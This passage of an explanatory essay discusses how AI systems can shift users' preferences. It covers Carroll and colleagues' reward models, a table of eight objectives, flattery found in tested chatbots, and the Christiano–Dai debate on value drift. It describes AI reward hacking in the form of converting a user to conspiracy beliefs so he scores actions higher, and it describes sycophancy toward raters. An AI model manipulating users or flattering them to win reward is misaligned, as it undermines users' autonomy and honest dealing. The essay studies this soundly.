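Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state, the AI acts, the state changes and the AI receives a reward. The AI's goal is to make the total reward as large as possible, according to one fixed rule for scoring actions. Carroll and colleagues let the rule change. They add the user's state of mind, θ (theta), which covers his preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the AI's actions affect it. Each state of mind scores actions differently:

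total reward = sum over all steps of R(θ, what happens at that step)

Nobody can calculate the total without first deciding whose θ to use: the user's at the start, at the end or at each moment.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first dislikes being shown them and scores it at −100. Once he has seen some, he becomes a believer and scores each further showing at +100. Suppose that the original Bob scores doing nothing at 0 and that the AI plans ten steps ahead. If the AI uses Bob's preferences at the time of each step, showing him conspiracy theories throughout totals −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the AI converts him. If it uses his original preferences for every step, the same plan totals −1,000, so the AI does nothing.

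Using the original preferences fails if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI first learns what he wants. The AI will then keep him a believer, and if he changes his mind, it will try to change it back. This objective also doesn't always prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

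Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The table shows what each implies for Bob if he starts out as a non-believer.

| Whose preferences count | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| His at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| His at the start | Nothing | Can lock in early preferences |
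| Those he would have had without the AI | Nothing | Gives up on helping him improve on them |
| His at each moment, with no influence allowed | Nothing | Often rules out any useful action |
| His at the next step only | Nothing | Less capable, and still rewards clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set he could come to have | Nothing | One objection can block everything |

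The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues proposed themselves, allows the AI to act only if no version of Bob would consider the outcome worse than if the AI had done nothing. But if these versions disagree enough, the AI can't act.

Limiting how far ahead the AI plans helps in some cases. An AI that counts Bob's feelings at each moment gains from changing him only if

number of steps > 1 + (first cost ÷ later gain per step)

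For Bob this means more than two steps. If his conversion improved each later day by only 1 point, the AI would gain from it only if it planned at least 102 days ahead. Carroll and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple setting with one irreversible change of preferences. If average satisfaction is higher after the change than it could ever be otherwise, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change. But a system that plans only a short way ahead can't take account of later harms, such as when clickbait pleases a user now but makes him distrust the service later.

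The numbers also don't determine whether the influence was bad. Suppose a frightened boy scores his first swimming lesson at −100, then learns to enjoy the water and scores every later lesson at +100. The arithmetic is the same as in Bob's case, but most people would want the assistant to encourage the boy. No formula for adding up satisfaction can determine which changes of mind are legitimate, so a designer also needs a view about that.

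These are toy examples, and nobody has shown how often real assistants face such choices. But the problem remained even when Carroll and colleagues gave the AI perfect knowledge of what every version of the user would want, so better methods for learning preferences won't solve it alone. They also argued that standard training resembles some of the flawed objectives. Raters who judge a chatbot's answer after reading it resemble Bob at the end, so training rewards the chatbot for winning them over by any means, including flattery. They still hoped that acceptable assistants are possible, because people often help one another without a theory of whose preferences should count.

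Later work has tried to allow more useful influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider the every-version rule too cautious, because people form preferences through interaction and influence is unavoidable. They would have an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, within limits on how it may change that person. One limit is on conflict between layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values. For example, an assistant that helps a man earn more for his family should not leave him so busy that he neglects them. Another limit is that the person should not look back at the end and prefer a readily available alternative.

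Neither limit would protect Bob, because as a convinced believer he may be perfectly consistent and will look back on his conversion with approval. Kanwal and Tran also want preferences to stay grounded in good evidence and protected from manipulation, so Bob's protection would depend mostly on these conditions. Their proposal is a sketch, and someone would still have to measure manipulation and decide how much to permit. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a whole population. It examines how strongly AI should follow people's current norms when circumstances change and people influence one another. This is closer to value drift, which concerns societies as well as single users.

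### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies have had to choose rules before a solution exists. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. Under this constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Claude should also encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that small nudges could affect society as a whole. The constitution allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection.

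OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says that an assistant must not steer users to serve its own agenda, whether by manipulating them psychologically, hiding relevant facts, or stressing some viewpoints and leaving out others. It also says that models should not flatter people.

Rules like these address deliberate manipulation better than accidental influence. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' study shifted people's priorities briefly, even though they had no agenda and were instructed not to argue for any value. Anthropic's test of what a user would endorse on reflection is more demanding, but it raises the problem of Plato's ten years. A user who has relied on Claude for a decade may endorse that reliance because it has changed him.

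Evidence on compliance is indirect. Cheng and colleagues found flattery in all the models they tested, including one of OpenAI's, which suggests that models may not reliably follow a rule against it. Sharma and colleagues' figures on how often users hand moral judgements over to Claude come from December 2025, before Anthropic published its current constitution, so they can serve only as a baseline for judging its effects. Both studies also examined what models said and what users did soon afterwards, but a model could follow every rule in each conversation while its users' values slowly changed over several years.

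### If most people do not care

Christiano's second objection in 2018 was that people fail to avert drift mainly because most of them do not care about averting it, rather than because they do not understand it. He thought most people also have no inclination to think carefully about how their own preferences change. Someone could try to make them care, but he called this a "huge morass" in which one competes with many other forces. The objection threatens Step 4, because knowledge about drift cannot prevent it if nobody wants to use that knowledge. People who expect to keep their present values, as many seem to, have even less reason to put effort into protecting them.

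This objection applies especially to decoupling, because Alice has to want ten years of sheltered thought enough to arrange them. If only one person in a hundred does so, the other 99 drift as before, and the effect on the world's average values is small unless that one person holds an unusually large share of power.

Dai replied that indifference might make research more valuable. If people don't mind how their values change, AI systems and their designers have more influence over the result, so it matters more whether the designers know how to use it well. And if people care only a little, they will accept protection from manipulation only when it is cheap and convenient, which gives researchers a reason to make it so. He also thought someone in his position could far more easily persuade a relatively small number of AI designers to build systems that help people develop their values than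 persuade every user to ask for them.

Christiano agreed that it was reasonable to try to influence changes most people care little about, for instance by building technology they accept as a default. He also thought a better understanding could be especially useful to the minority who care a lot. But he did not accept that indifference raises the returns to research, and he warned that some of this influence is close to zero-sum, because one group can shape other people's values only if rivals who want to shape them differently lose influence.

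If Dai is right, Step 4 depends more on what a few companies want than on what the public wants, and those companies have other goals. Carroll and colleagues point out that even a developer who cared only about users' welfare would not know how to avoid undesirable influence without making the system less useful. They add that real developers also face economic pressures that often conflict with that welfare. Designers who learned to guide people's values well would have some of the power that Lewis feared in the Conditioners, and most users would never have asked how the designers were using it.
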